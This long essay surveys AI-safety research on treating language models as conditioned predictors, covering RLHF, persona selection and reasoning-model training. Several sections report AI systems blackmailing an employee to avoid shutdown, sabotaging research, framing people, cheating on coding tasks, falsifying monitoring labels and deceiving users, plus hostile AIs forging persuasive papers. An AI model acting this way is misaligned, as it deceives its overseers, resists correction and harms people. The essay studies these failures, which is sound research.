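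A predictor need not be superhuman to give dangerous advice. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries hard to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Following that researcher's advice would be a mistake, even if the researcher had only ordinary abilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor gives people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of having produced a full solution by the date in the prompt. It gives a 1 in 100,000 chance to the existence of a hostile AI, which would publish a misleading solution one time in ten. Multiplying these gives another 1 in 1,000,000. Write c for the chance that people produce the document and h for the chance that a hostile AI exists and produces it. If we ignore jokes and other explanations, Bayes' rule gives

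P(hostile author, given the document) = h / (h + c)

which is 50% here. Half of the papers that the model writes would be its best guess at a hostile AI's work, and developers could not tell which half, since both kinds claim to solve alignment. If they ask instead for something that people achieve 1 time in 10,000, the risk falls to about 1%.

| Chance that people produce the document | Chance that a hostile AI wrote it |
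|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |

The predictor works perfectly in every row. The 50% row is for a conditioned model about 13 nats from its base model, and the 1% row is for one about 9 nats away. The silent teacher's limit of 10 nats would therefore have allowed a risk of about 2%.

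### The floor

Developers who accept a risk of at most t have to keep to requests for which

c ≥ h · (1 − t) / t

With t = 1%, people must be at least 99 times as likely as a hostile AI to produce the document. In the example, this means they must have at least about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it. A request below that minimum is unacceptable, however carefully someone words it, because a capable hostile AI can fake whatever the developers choose to look for.

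Adding details to the prompt to rule out jokes can therefore make matters worse. Almost any real solution would get news coverage, so mentioning coverage in the prompt hardly lowers c. But a real solution could well have a different author, month of publication or journal from the one specified, so each of these details lowers c, and a hostile AI can easily supply them all.

James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (2022) worked out the arithmetic in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, under the harsher assumption that a hostile AI, if it exists, meets any condition with near certainty. The value of h is then 1 in 100,000, and a request that people meet 1 time in 10,000 carries a risk of 9%. They also compare the request with other plans. By their rule, nobody should condition on an event less likely than the odds that a hostile AI exists multiplied by the odds that some other plan succeeds.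 If another plan succeeds three times in four, its odds are 3 to 1, and the limit in this example is about 3 in 100,000. They advise staying far above the limit, because going near it would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

It may seem odd that predicting people should ever beat having people do the work. But researchers in a predicted world only need to write the solution down, and developers in the real world can then use it. Let n be the probability that the predicted world contains no hostile AI, and c the chance that a plan would succeed if people carried it out. Carrying it out works with probability c. Conditioning on its success and copying the result works with probability

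n · c / (n · c + 1 − n)

which is the larger of the two when c < 2 − 1/n. If n is 0.99999, conditioning is better for practically any plan. If n is 0.6, it is better only for plans with less than a one in three chance of success, and if n is 0.5 or lower it is never better. The formula assumes that the real world contains no hostile AI yet, on the grounds that all is lost if it does.

Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the 2023 paper, objected in the comments that the hostile AI has to guess what developers will ask for. If they choose at random among ten equally useful conditions, the AI can guess correctly at most one time in ten. Lucassen answered with an example of four mutually exclusive conditions, each with a 1 in 8 chance of arising naturally. If developers pick one at random, a hostile AI guesses it 1 time in 4, so seeing the condition met doubles the odds that such an AI exists. Conditioning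 on any one of the four being met, which has a 1 in 2 chance of happening naturally, also doubles the odds. At least in this example, randomising is no better than making a vaguer request, and Jermyn accepted the practical conclusion that developers should ask for the least specific thing that would serve.

The floor also depends on the risk that people want help with. Conditioning is safe when hostile AI is unlikely, because h is small, but then the world was already fairly safe. If hostile AI is likely, there is good reason to distrust the predictor's papers on how to prevent it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning reduces the overall danger only if developers find some way around this dependence.

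### Worlds without advanced AI, and the past

Developers could condition the predictor on an event that explains why nobody in the predicted world has built advanced AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster at chip factories, a solar flare, a collapse of investment in AI, or even a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive. This lowers the chance that a hostile AI appears during the predicted years, but not the chance that one already existed at the start and faked the reports of the event.

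The disaster's own improbability also lowers c. If the predictor assigns a war a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the survivors a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving alignment, c is again 1 in 1,000,000. c depends on the predictor's estimate of the war's probability, and a model that predicts international politics better than its developers might assign the war a far lower probability than they would.

Developers could condition the predictor on a world whose AI systems are probably benign, for example because every major laboratory has adopted a safe method of building them. But they would have to specify that method. If they could do so confidently, they might as well use it directly, unless the predicted world has something the real one lacks, such as much better coordination between laboratories.

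Predicting the past lowers h. A model trained only on text from before 2015, for example, should give very little probability to a hostile superintelligence existing by then. If h falls from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000,000 and c stays the same, the risk of the request that carried a 50% risk falls to 0.1%. A prediction about the past also cannot cause what it predicts. However, c falls along with h, because the model has less information and the researchers it predicts had less earlier work to build on.

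Training on everything and then asking about a changed past avoids losing data, but the training data shows that the changes never happened. Given reports of a nuclear war in 2020, the model might reasonably treat them as fiction or as a sign that someone has tampered with the record. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* describes the same problem. If the model is not allowed to simulate itself, it is hard to introduce future research into the past without making a malicious AI the most likely explanation.

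Another risk remains regardless of which date developers choose. A predictor with a broad enough range of hypotheses may give some weight to the possibility that all its data come from a simulation run by a hostile AI to influence its predictions. Whatever developers condition on could happen in the simulation too. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that conditioning can fix this and think it will probably take tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

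### Taking AI out of the training data

A model trained only on human-written text may learn that its data source records only people, and so predict only human writing even in a world full of AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues see several ways this could fail. If a few AI-written texts slip through the filter, the model would learn that its data source includes them. Nobody knows how to control what a model learns about the way its data were collected. And a hostile AI could persuade or trick people into writing what it wants, and that text would pass the filter because a person wrote it.

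Lucassen and Hubinger mention a different kind of filter, which removes whatever makes the model assign a high probability to a manipulative AI. This would lower h directly but also make the model somewhat less capable.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested something close to this. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on datasets that differed only in their content about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and put it in situations with two possible actions. In one situation, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The table gives the share of harmful choices, first on questions whose scenarios also appeared in documents added to the training data, and then on questions for which no such documents were added.

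| Training data | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI makes a model more likely to predict that an AI assistant will behave badly. Removing that text from the training data helped, but adding good examples helped much more, perhaps because many of them describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. The effect persisted after further training as a chat assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI also behaved better than the ordinary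 one after this training.

The experiments used small models, one training run for each kind of data, and questions with two options, so they provide little evidence about how a strong system would act over a long task. But they are relevant here because they measure what a model predicts a text's author will do once it takes that author to be an AI. In the example above, the one-in-ten chance that the hostile AI publishes a misleading solution would also have to come from training text, and good examples might lower it.

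They might not lower it enough when the author is an AI that has single-handedly solved alignment, because such an AI would be superhuman. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Hubinger remarked in 2025 that pretraining text portrays superhuman AI far more negatively than other AI, so things could get much worse once models see themselves as superhuman.

### Several small requests, or a proof

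Splitting the problem can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the one-in-a-million solution consists of two independent halves, each of which people would find 1 time in 1,000. Requesting each half separately carries a risk of 0.1% per request, or about 0.2% in total, compared with 50% for requesting the whole solution at once.

This works only if the two halves are separate. If the second prompt includes the answer to the first, it describes a world in which a lot of research appeared at once, and the two small probabilities multiply again. Hubinger and colleagues note that this rules out most schemes in which a model builds on its own earlier answers. Splitting off an easy step can also lower the chance of a safe result. By the formulas in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, if the chance of a hostile AI is 10% and the two steps succeed naturally 90% and 10% of the time, one joint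 request is safe 45% of the time, while two separate requests are both safe 42% of the time.

Small risks also add up. If each request has a 1% chance of producing a hostile answer, a hundred independent requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one. But the requests may not be independent. If the predictor is in effect certain whether hostile AI exists, and only the developers are unsure, then every answer comes from the same kind of author and further requests add no risk.

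Another option is to accept that the author may be hostile and allow only answers that would be harmless whoever wrote them. Hubinger and colleagues considered restricting the model to proofs that a computer can check, but were doubtful because almost nothing people want from a powerful AI can be stated in a form that allows proof. The Riemann hypothesis could be stated that way. Mathematicians had already written an exact statement of it in Lean, so they could confirm within a day that the proof was correct, before anyone fully understood it. Nobody has an exact statement of what it would mean to solve alignment, so a paper on the subject has to persuade its readers, and a hostile author would concentrate on persuading them.

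### Asking for less

The remaining option is to request only what people might well have produced. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring the quality of the answers at each step, and stopping when they no longer improve. Going further adds risk without improving the answers. GPT-3.5 could not have solved alignment whatever title it was given, so a title that promised a full solution was a poor choice. They also consider asking the model how best to condition predictors. People are more likely to make progress on that than on alignment as a whole, so a human author is more plausible.

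"Conditioning Predictive Models" puts the ceiling for this approach at what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Past that, the chance that humans produced the work is practically zero, so the model predicts an AI author whatever else the prompt contains. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot align systems of unlimited ability. The hope is that the first models able to change the world will fall below the ceiling, and that research extracted from them will help align the next ones.

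That hope was more plausible in 2023. A predictor restricted to human authors would probably now be worse at mathematics than AI systems already in use, which have settled questions that people had worked on for decades. Human authors may be capable of more than the historical record suggests, since no large group of experts has ever had five years of ideal working conditions. Masullo's draft may also yet turn out to be a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a company that kept to the restriction would give up results that its competitors can get.

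### Whether models infer authors at all

The calculation describes an ideal predictor, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well it describes a real one. In their own test with dates, the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted snow in New York in July and a report on midterm elections in years that had none. A model that misses such errors is unlikely to be considering who might have forged the document. But this was a 2022 model, and more capable models should be better at this kind of careful inference.

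There is better evidence that models pick up traces of an author. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code seem to have inferred that a malicious programmer wrote it. Li and colleagues had models judge how test-like real conversations seemed. Which AI system had written the assistant's side explained 11% of the variation, and every judge found the same Claude model's conversations the most natural, though reacting to style in this way is much less than suspecting a motive.

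A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models*, an earlier post about the same proposal, objected that simulating a whole world would take far too much computation. The commenter argued that a superhuman model would instead work like a forecaster who compares hundreds of partial theories, and that one might as well ask it directly which course of action is most likely to solve alignment. That may well be how such a model works, but the problem remains. A predictor can apply Bayes' rule to a weighted list of explanations without simulating a world, and a good forecaster's list would include the possibility that a hostile author wrote the text. Asking directly doesn't help either, because a predictor still answers with whatever text would most plausibly follow the question.

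In practice, developers also seldom know which condition a prompt imposes. The heading with "ARC Technical Report" worked better than the one without it, but nobody knows what condition it imposed. If developers try several prompts and keep the one that produces the most impressive paper, they are selecting for a score, and a faulty score can favour a persuasive paper over a correct one. Reward training makes the condition even harder to identify because nobody writes it down.

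In a later LessWrong discussion, one critic argued that the proposal would work only if models generalised almost exactly like the ideal predictor. The critic also thought much larger models would be far more dangerous, and expected that developers would have to wait for them before careful conditioning produced research as useful as reward training could get from smaller models. A defender replied that companies will build the larger models anyway, and that a strong predictor may start to predict manipulated text whatever its developers use it for. On that view, hostile authors are worth studying even if nobody asks a model for a finished solution to alignment.

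## A chat assistant trained on human ratings

Developers of chat assistants rely on human ratings instead of a written condition. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis, named by Hubinger and colleagues, is that training on these ratings still yields a predictor. If it is true, the finished assistant outputs whatever text would probably follow under some condition, such as that a helpful assistant is speaking. The alternative is that the training produces an agent, which chooses its replies for their effects.

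The exact optimum of KL-penalised training is a conditioned base model, but a model could match that optimum on every training prompt and still differ from it elsewhere. The hypothesis concerns how an assistant generalises, so the useful evidence comes from situations unlike those in training. Some developers would prefer an assistant with good aims of its own, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that current methods might be unable to produce one if the hypothesis is true.

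### Where predictors and agents should part ways

*Agents vs predictors*, a follow-up to "Conditioning Predictive Models", describes a test that anyone can run. The tester fills the prompt with examples of the assistant behaving badly, then makes a new request. An agent with good aims should behave well despite the examples, while a predictor should infer that the assistant in this text behaves badly and continue the bad behaviour.

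A predictor might need very few examples of bad replies to shift towards predicting a bad assistant. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to a bad assistant, which misbehaves in half of its replies, and 99% to a good one, which misbehaves in 1 reply in 100. By Bayes' rule, one bad reply raises the probability of the bad assistant to 34%, two raise it to 96%, and three to 99.9%.

Deployed assistants behave somewhat like this. People often get harmful answers by writing the start of the assistant's reply themselves, such as a sentence agreeing to help. Marks and colleagues explain that helping is the consistent way to continue such a sentence. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, describes giving Claude 4 Opus a system prompt (the operator's text at the start of a conversation) saying it was May 2028 and implying that the model was a misaligned superintelligence. Claude played the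 part tenaciously.

But an agent that aims to follow instructions would also play a role when asked. A model that ignored the bad examples in its prompt could still be a predictor, because developers can train on such prompts. A predictor of an assistant that always recovers from its mistakes would recover too.

Another test is to tell the model what helpful AI systems usually do in some situation. This should affect a predictor of helpful systems more than an agent trying to help. It will probably affect the agent too, because other systems' choices are evidence about what helps, so the test can only rank models as more or less like predictors. It also works only if the model believes what it is told.

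A predictor should also mix the behaviour of everyone it might be predicting. If 1% of deceptive AI systems would fall for a certain trap, a single deceptive agent has a 99% chance of never falling for it, however often developers set it. But if a predictor of deceptive systems samples a new system to imitate each time, about 1% of its replies will reveal the deception, and 300 attempts will expose it 95% of the time. *Agents vs predictors* considers the two about equally dangerous when they act directly in the world, but expects the predictor to be easier to detect and correct.

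### Equal scores under different conditions

Even if an assistant is a predictor, human ratings do not determine what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues note that rewarding a model for helpfulness could lead it to predict a very helpful AI, an AI that pretends to be helpful, or simply helpful text. All three earn the same reward if they produce the same replies.

More ratings do not help distinguish a sincere assistant from a pretender. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and these ratings are equally likely under both. If the base model assigns a sincere assistant nine times the probability of a pretender, the trained model does too, however many ratings it is trained on. Given a request that the two would handle differently, it should produce the pretender's reply one time in ten. Ratings could change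 the odds only if they covered situations in which the pretender behaves worse, but a competent pretender behaves well in any situation that raters check.

The odds therefore come from pre-training, which may be why adding stories about well-behaved AI affected the models that Tice and colleagues trained so much. Hubinger and colleagues advise against training a predictor to act as an AI, because it will then predict what an AI would do. Developers of chat assistants do so anyway, and according to Marks and colleagues, one of the first things a model learns after pre-training is that the character it plays is an AI.

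Some rewards are more ambiguous than others. A reward of one point for a cat in the camera frame corresponds to the condition that a cat is there. A reward for images that people find beautiful could correspond to a more beautiful world, to a particular rater's taste, or to someone who wants that rater's approval. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking raters how likely a reply is to have some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. The same calculation made the blunt and polite replies equally likely in the earlier example. This gives the update the right size, but the condition is still that a rater approves, and a pretender can meet it.

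### Early evidence, from 2022 and 2023

The first assistants were obviously less varied in their replies than their base models. Hubinger and colleagues cite a model that learned to avoid harm and then refused even innocuous requests. The target distribution keeps the variety among equally good replies, so they infer from this loss that assistants might also differ from a conditioned base model in more worrying ways.

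They explain the loss using the two directions of KL divergence. Suppose people give ten answers to a question equally often. A model that always gives the same one of them has a KL(model, people) of only 2.3 nats, but its KL(people, model) is infinite because it assigns zero probability to the other nine.

Pre-training reduces KL(people, model), so it heavily penalises a model for leaving out things that people write. Training on ratings is closer to reducing KL(model, people), since raters judge what a model writes and never see what it leaves out. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the resulting loss of variety might even make a model safer, because a model meant to predict people should not keep writing things that no person would.

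A loss of variety in an assistant's responses is weak evidence about whether it is an agent, since OpenAI's text-davinci-002 seems to have lost variety without any reward model. Christiano agreed in 2023 that models had lost variety across many subjects, and thought developers had intended this.

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As Hubinger and colleagues summarise the result, models trained with the penalty earned more proxy reward at a given distance from the base model than models trained without it, but no more true reward. Developers could get as much true reward by training without the penalty and stopping at that distance. The theory predicts the extra proxy reward, since the target distribution earns the most proxy reward possible for its divergence from the base model. Because true reward did not also rise, the extra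 proxy reward probably came from errors in the reward model.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that having a limit on divergence matters more than what form the limit takes. They concede that Korbak and colleagues' proof does not cover early stopping, and that how much reward a model earns is a separate question from how it generalises. They add that a larger model mainly raised the starting level of true reward in these experiments, as one would expect if RLHF selects from what the base model can already do. Other hypotheses may well predict the same result.

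A commenter on their post suspected that developers use a much weaker penalty than Bayesian updating requires, which has the same effect as updating on every training example 50 times. If the rewards are log-likelihoods, this corresponds to a β of 0.02. Such a model may still be a conditioned predictor, but it would be far too confident in its raters.

### The 2023 argument over RLHF

In the comments on Christiano's post about the impact of RLHF research, one commenter argued that conditioning is safe because a base model's predictions are learned from the real world, and that RLHF damages those predictions. Real conversations are often rude, so a model trained to be polite has to predict a world like ours but with nicer conversations. According to the commenter, this change spreads to the model's other predictions in ways nobody can foresee. Christiano replied that nearly all the differences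 in question came from supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on chosen examples. Christiano saw no reason why predicting human demonstrators should be less safe than predicting internet text, and asked for a detailed argument or direct evidence.

Conditioning also has side effects. A base model conditioned on politeness will predict more letters from solicitors and fewer football chants, as it should. Broad changes therefore count against RLHF only if they differ from those the corresponding condition would cause. Betley and colleagues later trained models on insecure code and found direct evidence that narrow training can change a model broadly. But that training was also supervised, so the result supports the commenter's worry without showing that RLHF is worse.

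The same commenter worried that RLHF concentrates a model's abilities on characters that pursue goals, which also tend to want to preserve themselves. Christiano answered that conditioning a model to do anything useful has the same effect, and that people with goals wrote the internet text it was trained on. Another participant explained the effect of conditioning using rating labels like those of Korbak and colleagues. The outputs labelled good will mostly be those in which the base model happened to imitate someone capable and purposeful, so conditioning on that label selects the same characters as RLHF.

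This seems right. Suppose purposeful characters write 20% of a base model's replies, and raters like 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Purposeful characters then write 60% of the replies that raters like. A perfect model conditioned on the "liked" label would produce the same share, as would training on a reward of 0 or 1 with a small KL penalty. The commenter who raised the worry replied that it did not depend on reinforcement learning as such, and was mainly about how far companies would scale up RLHF.

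Tests at the time could not settle whether RLHF encourages deception. Anthropic had found that assistants trained with RLHF expressed a wish not to be shut down, and some people took this as a sign that it does. Christiano did not think this was a reasonable interpretation, and another commenter pointed out that large pretrained models expressed the same wish without any RLHF.

Another argument for conditioning concerned calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often things happen. The commenter who made it imagined a probe, a tool that reads a network's internal activity and estimates whether the network represents its own statement as true. Developers reward one model for high probe readings, then train a second model to copy the first one's text. Both models write the same things, but the first should get higher readings because training shaped its internal activity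 to produce them. The commenter expected a pure predictor to resemble the second model and be easier to inspect, since any aim of its own would bias its predictions and training would correct the bias.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues similarly from the idea that a simulator does not share its characters' aims. *FAQ*, an essay on what it calls goal agnosticism, describes a system whose only preferences are about how its outputs depend on its inputs, so by default it has no incentive to act on the world. In a discussion of the *FAQ*, a defender of goal agnosticism conceded that the character that developers build on such a system will almost certainly have goals, and that people could still misuse the system by accident.

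Christiano found this way of thinking hard to follow, because developers know what they optimised a model for but not what, if anything, the model itself optimises. A model with ambitious aims could predict accurately because doing so serves those aims, and its predictions would then show no bias for training to correct. Defenders of calibration consider this possibility exotic. They may be right, but their argument assumes that it doesn't happen.

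The argument also does not apply to current assistants. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* excludes models that have lost their calibration through reinforcement learning or other fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed one sign of this loss when it predicted that coin flips would favour harmless tasks.

Christiano did accept one simple reason to think imitation is safer. A model that imitates people will not deliberately do things they would not do, whereas a model trained for reward may find creative and harmful ways to earn it. The two sides nearly agreed on this point, but still disagreed about how far RLHF on ordinary chat produces a model that looks for such ways.

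### What insecure code implies about its author

Marks and colleagues propose predicting the effect of training on any example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that request. They expect the assistant to become more like that character. For example, they use this method to explain the results of Betley and colleagues, arguing that insecure code implied a malicious author.

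The proposal also implies that training a model to write insecure code should not make it broadly misaligned if the user asks for insecure code, since writing it is then no longer a sign of malice. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. (both 2025) tested this by changing the requests accordingly and training on essentially the same code. The models did not become broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Marks et al. compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

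Cheating seems to work the same way. *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's research, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led to sabotage and talk of world domination. Another unofficial summary, *Persona selection model*, adds that these effects disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating.

Other examples do not involve malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training included no examples of an assistant replying in German. The training did not reward German replies, so this looks much more like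 learning a fact about a character than acquiring a goal.

Researchers have also found traces of these characters inside models. Wang and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that affects the misbehaviour caused by such training. Amplifying the pattern strengthens the misbehaviour, and suppressing it weakens the misbehaviour. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the helpful assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent people with traits similar to the assistant's.

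An agent hypothesis can explain some of these results. A system that had acquired a general aim of causing harm would also misbehave outside coding, and could draw on what it had learned about villains. Inoculation prompting is harder to explain this way if the code alone determines the aim, but easy to explain if the model learns to do as users ask, which is as natural an aim for an agent as for a character. The bird-name and Pangolin results fit conditioning best. The experiments make the RLHF conditioning hypothesis more plausible by showing that models can treat examples as evidence about a character, but they do not test it on RLHF, and most used supervised training on narrow data.

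Persona selection is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues suggest that when an assistant states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model is portraying a sensible character but lacks the skill to do it well. This is often plausible, but the same explanation could fit almost any strange behaviour.

### The character and the model that plays it

Even if the assistant is a character, the model that plays it might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes and could stop playing it.

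Outside the chat format, assistants mostly behave like base models. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation markers. It wrote the technical data that would surround that sentence in a file of computer code, rather than a poem. If the model contained a hidden agent with its own aims, those aims might be expected to appear outside the chat format, but in typical cases none do.

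There are exceptions besides the coin flips. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on how to make anthrax, it changed the subject every time. A faithful predictor of documents would sometimes have continued the text. They suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes. An agent with the assistant's preferences would also change the subject, so the exceptions are evidence against a pure predictor but don't favour either explanation.

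A model could also fall somewhere between a predictor and an agent. Suppose it can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. With the switch, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a whole still deceives its users.

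Marks and colleagues call the part that chooses the character a router. A router trained to keep users engaged could pick whichever character holds their attention, even if none of the characters cares about engagement. Every reply would read like something a plausible person wrote, but the router would still be choosing characters to raise a score. By the definitions used so far, a router that tests characters to find which scores best is an optimiser, though perhaps a very simple one. Marks and colleagues expect a simple router's goal to be predictable from its training and to generalise poorly to very different situations.

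Marks and colleagues regard their evidence on this as weak. They give two reasons to expect that characters explain most of an assistant's behaviour. Later training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has, and reusing a character is an easy way to meet the demands of that training. Both reasons apply best to ordinary chat. In the shorter version of their essay, they ask whether longer and more intensive training will make assistants less like characters.

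### Refusing to blackmail, with and without reasons

In one of Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, an AI reads a company's emails and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some Claude models blackmailed Kyle. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why the models did this and what kind of training would prevent it.

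Anthropic's researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the behaviour might have carried over from other training, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was the main cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Given a task with tools and a dramatic plot, the model fell back on its pre-training and continued the story as an AI in fiction might. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, adds that a scaled-down version of the usual training reduced the problem only slightly in a smaller model and soon stopped helping.

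In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. This fits a predictor whose safety training taught it safe behaviour for one character, whereas an agent with stable aims would have little reason to behave differently under another name.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. The table gives the share of tests in which the model took a harmful action, averaged over blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

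| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | about 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row counts against the view that training on examples is simply conditioning. All of the roughly 10,000 examples showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. A predictor that updated correctly on them should almost never give in, yet the rate of giving in fell by only a third. In some examples the assistant did the right thing while ignoring the chance to do wrong, which revealed little about its character but still showed clearly how it behaves.

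The team got explanations by adding instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning while the model wrote its examples, then removing the instructions before training. If each example is evidence about a character, a stated reason is better evidence than an action, because many kinds of character would leave Kyle alone. But an agent learning values could also learn more from reasons than from actions alone, so the improvement is consistent with both accounts.

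In the advice examples, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The AI itself faced no temptation. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the trained model still took harmful actions 19% of the time.

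Training also worked without any examples of conversation. The team wrote documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves admirably, then trained models on them as ordinary pre-training text. A large set of these documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is some of the best evidence for the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, because changing how the base model predicts an AI will behave changed how the finished assistant behaved. If reward training had built an agent from scratch, the earlier stories should have mattered much less. But the reinforcement learning in these experiments targeted harmlessness, so it did not push the model away from the character in the stories.

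Such training can generalise poorly. Training on temptations like those in the test made models appear safer in that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. The model trained on advice did best in the broader audit. Even Opus 4.5 answers differently depending on whether it is asked what Claude believes or what the model itself believes. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is not fully attached to the character.

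Better training has not ended the problem across the industry. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented case studies of models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI systems. Such behaviour could come from a conditioned predictor whose condition does not cover the situation or from an agent pursuing a goal, and the outcome alone does not show which.

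Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Their stories and advice change how the model predicts a good assistant would behave, but each time cheating succeeded, training would push the model to predict that this particular assistant cheats.

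## Reasoning models trained on tasks with checkable answers

Companies now train language models heavily on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers and code that must pass tests. This training produced reasoning models, which write long step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and agents that use tools to do software work. The reward depends only on the check, so the model's text need not resemble anything a person would write.

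### Many attempts and one check

The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives 1 point to every attempt that passes and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen3-14B-Base this way on 48,000 maths problems. Each of their 200 training steps used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the model wrote about 1.6 million attempts in all.

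The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, GRPO reinforces each success three times as strongly as it discourages each failure. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem because the results don't differ. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of 16 contains a success only 1.6% of the time. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which such training worked best on problems that the model didn't already solve but didn't find impossible.

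For agents, an attempt is a whole run of actions and observations, such as commands and the computer's output. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the checker grades only the finished run, and training maximises the average reward with no KL penalty. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as optional in maths training too.

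### What is left of the equivalence

Without a KL penalty, the conditioned model is no longer the only optimum, because every mixture of passing answers scores equally well. An agent also writes only part of each transcript, and the rest is output from the real machines that run its commands. Conditioning whole transcripts on success would therefore condition on lucky machine output as well. Many training runs for coding start from a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions, so any conditioning applies to that model and not to the base model.

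Training might stay close to conditioning even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the model nearest the starting one in KL divergence, among the always-passing models the network can represent. If the network can represent the filtered distribution, training converges to it. Cheng and colleagues prove a less reassuring result for a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. If the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the result is the original model conditioned on the strategies that training favours. With no penalty, the model collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start.

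These results differ because the two papers idealise training differently. Shenfeld and colleagues treat each update as a complete refit to the model's own passing outputs, which preserves their relative odds. Cheng and colleagues treat training as many tiny updates. In their account, if one correct strategy has a probability of 30% and another has 10%, the model uses the first three times as often, so training reinforces it three times as much and the gap widens. Real runs take small steps, so this account probably describes them better. It also fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that, across 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after.

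### Whether the base model could already do it

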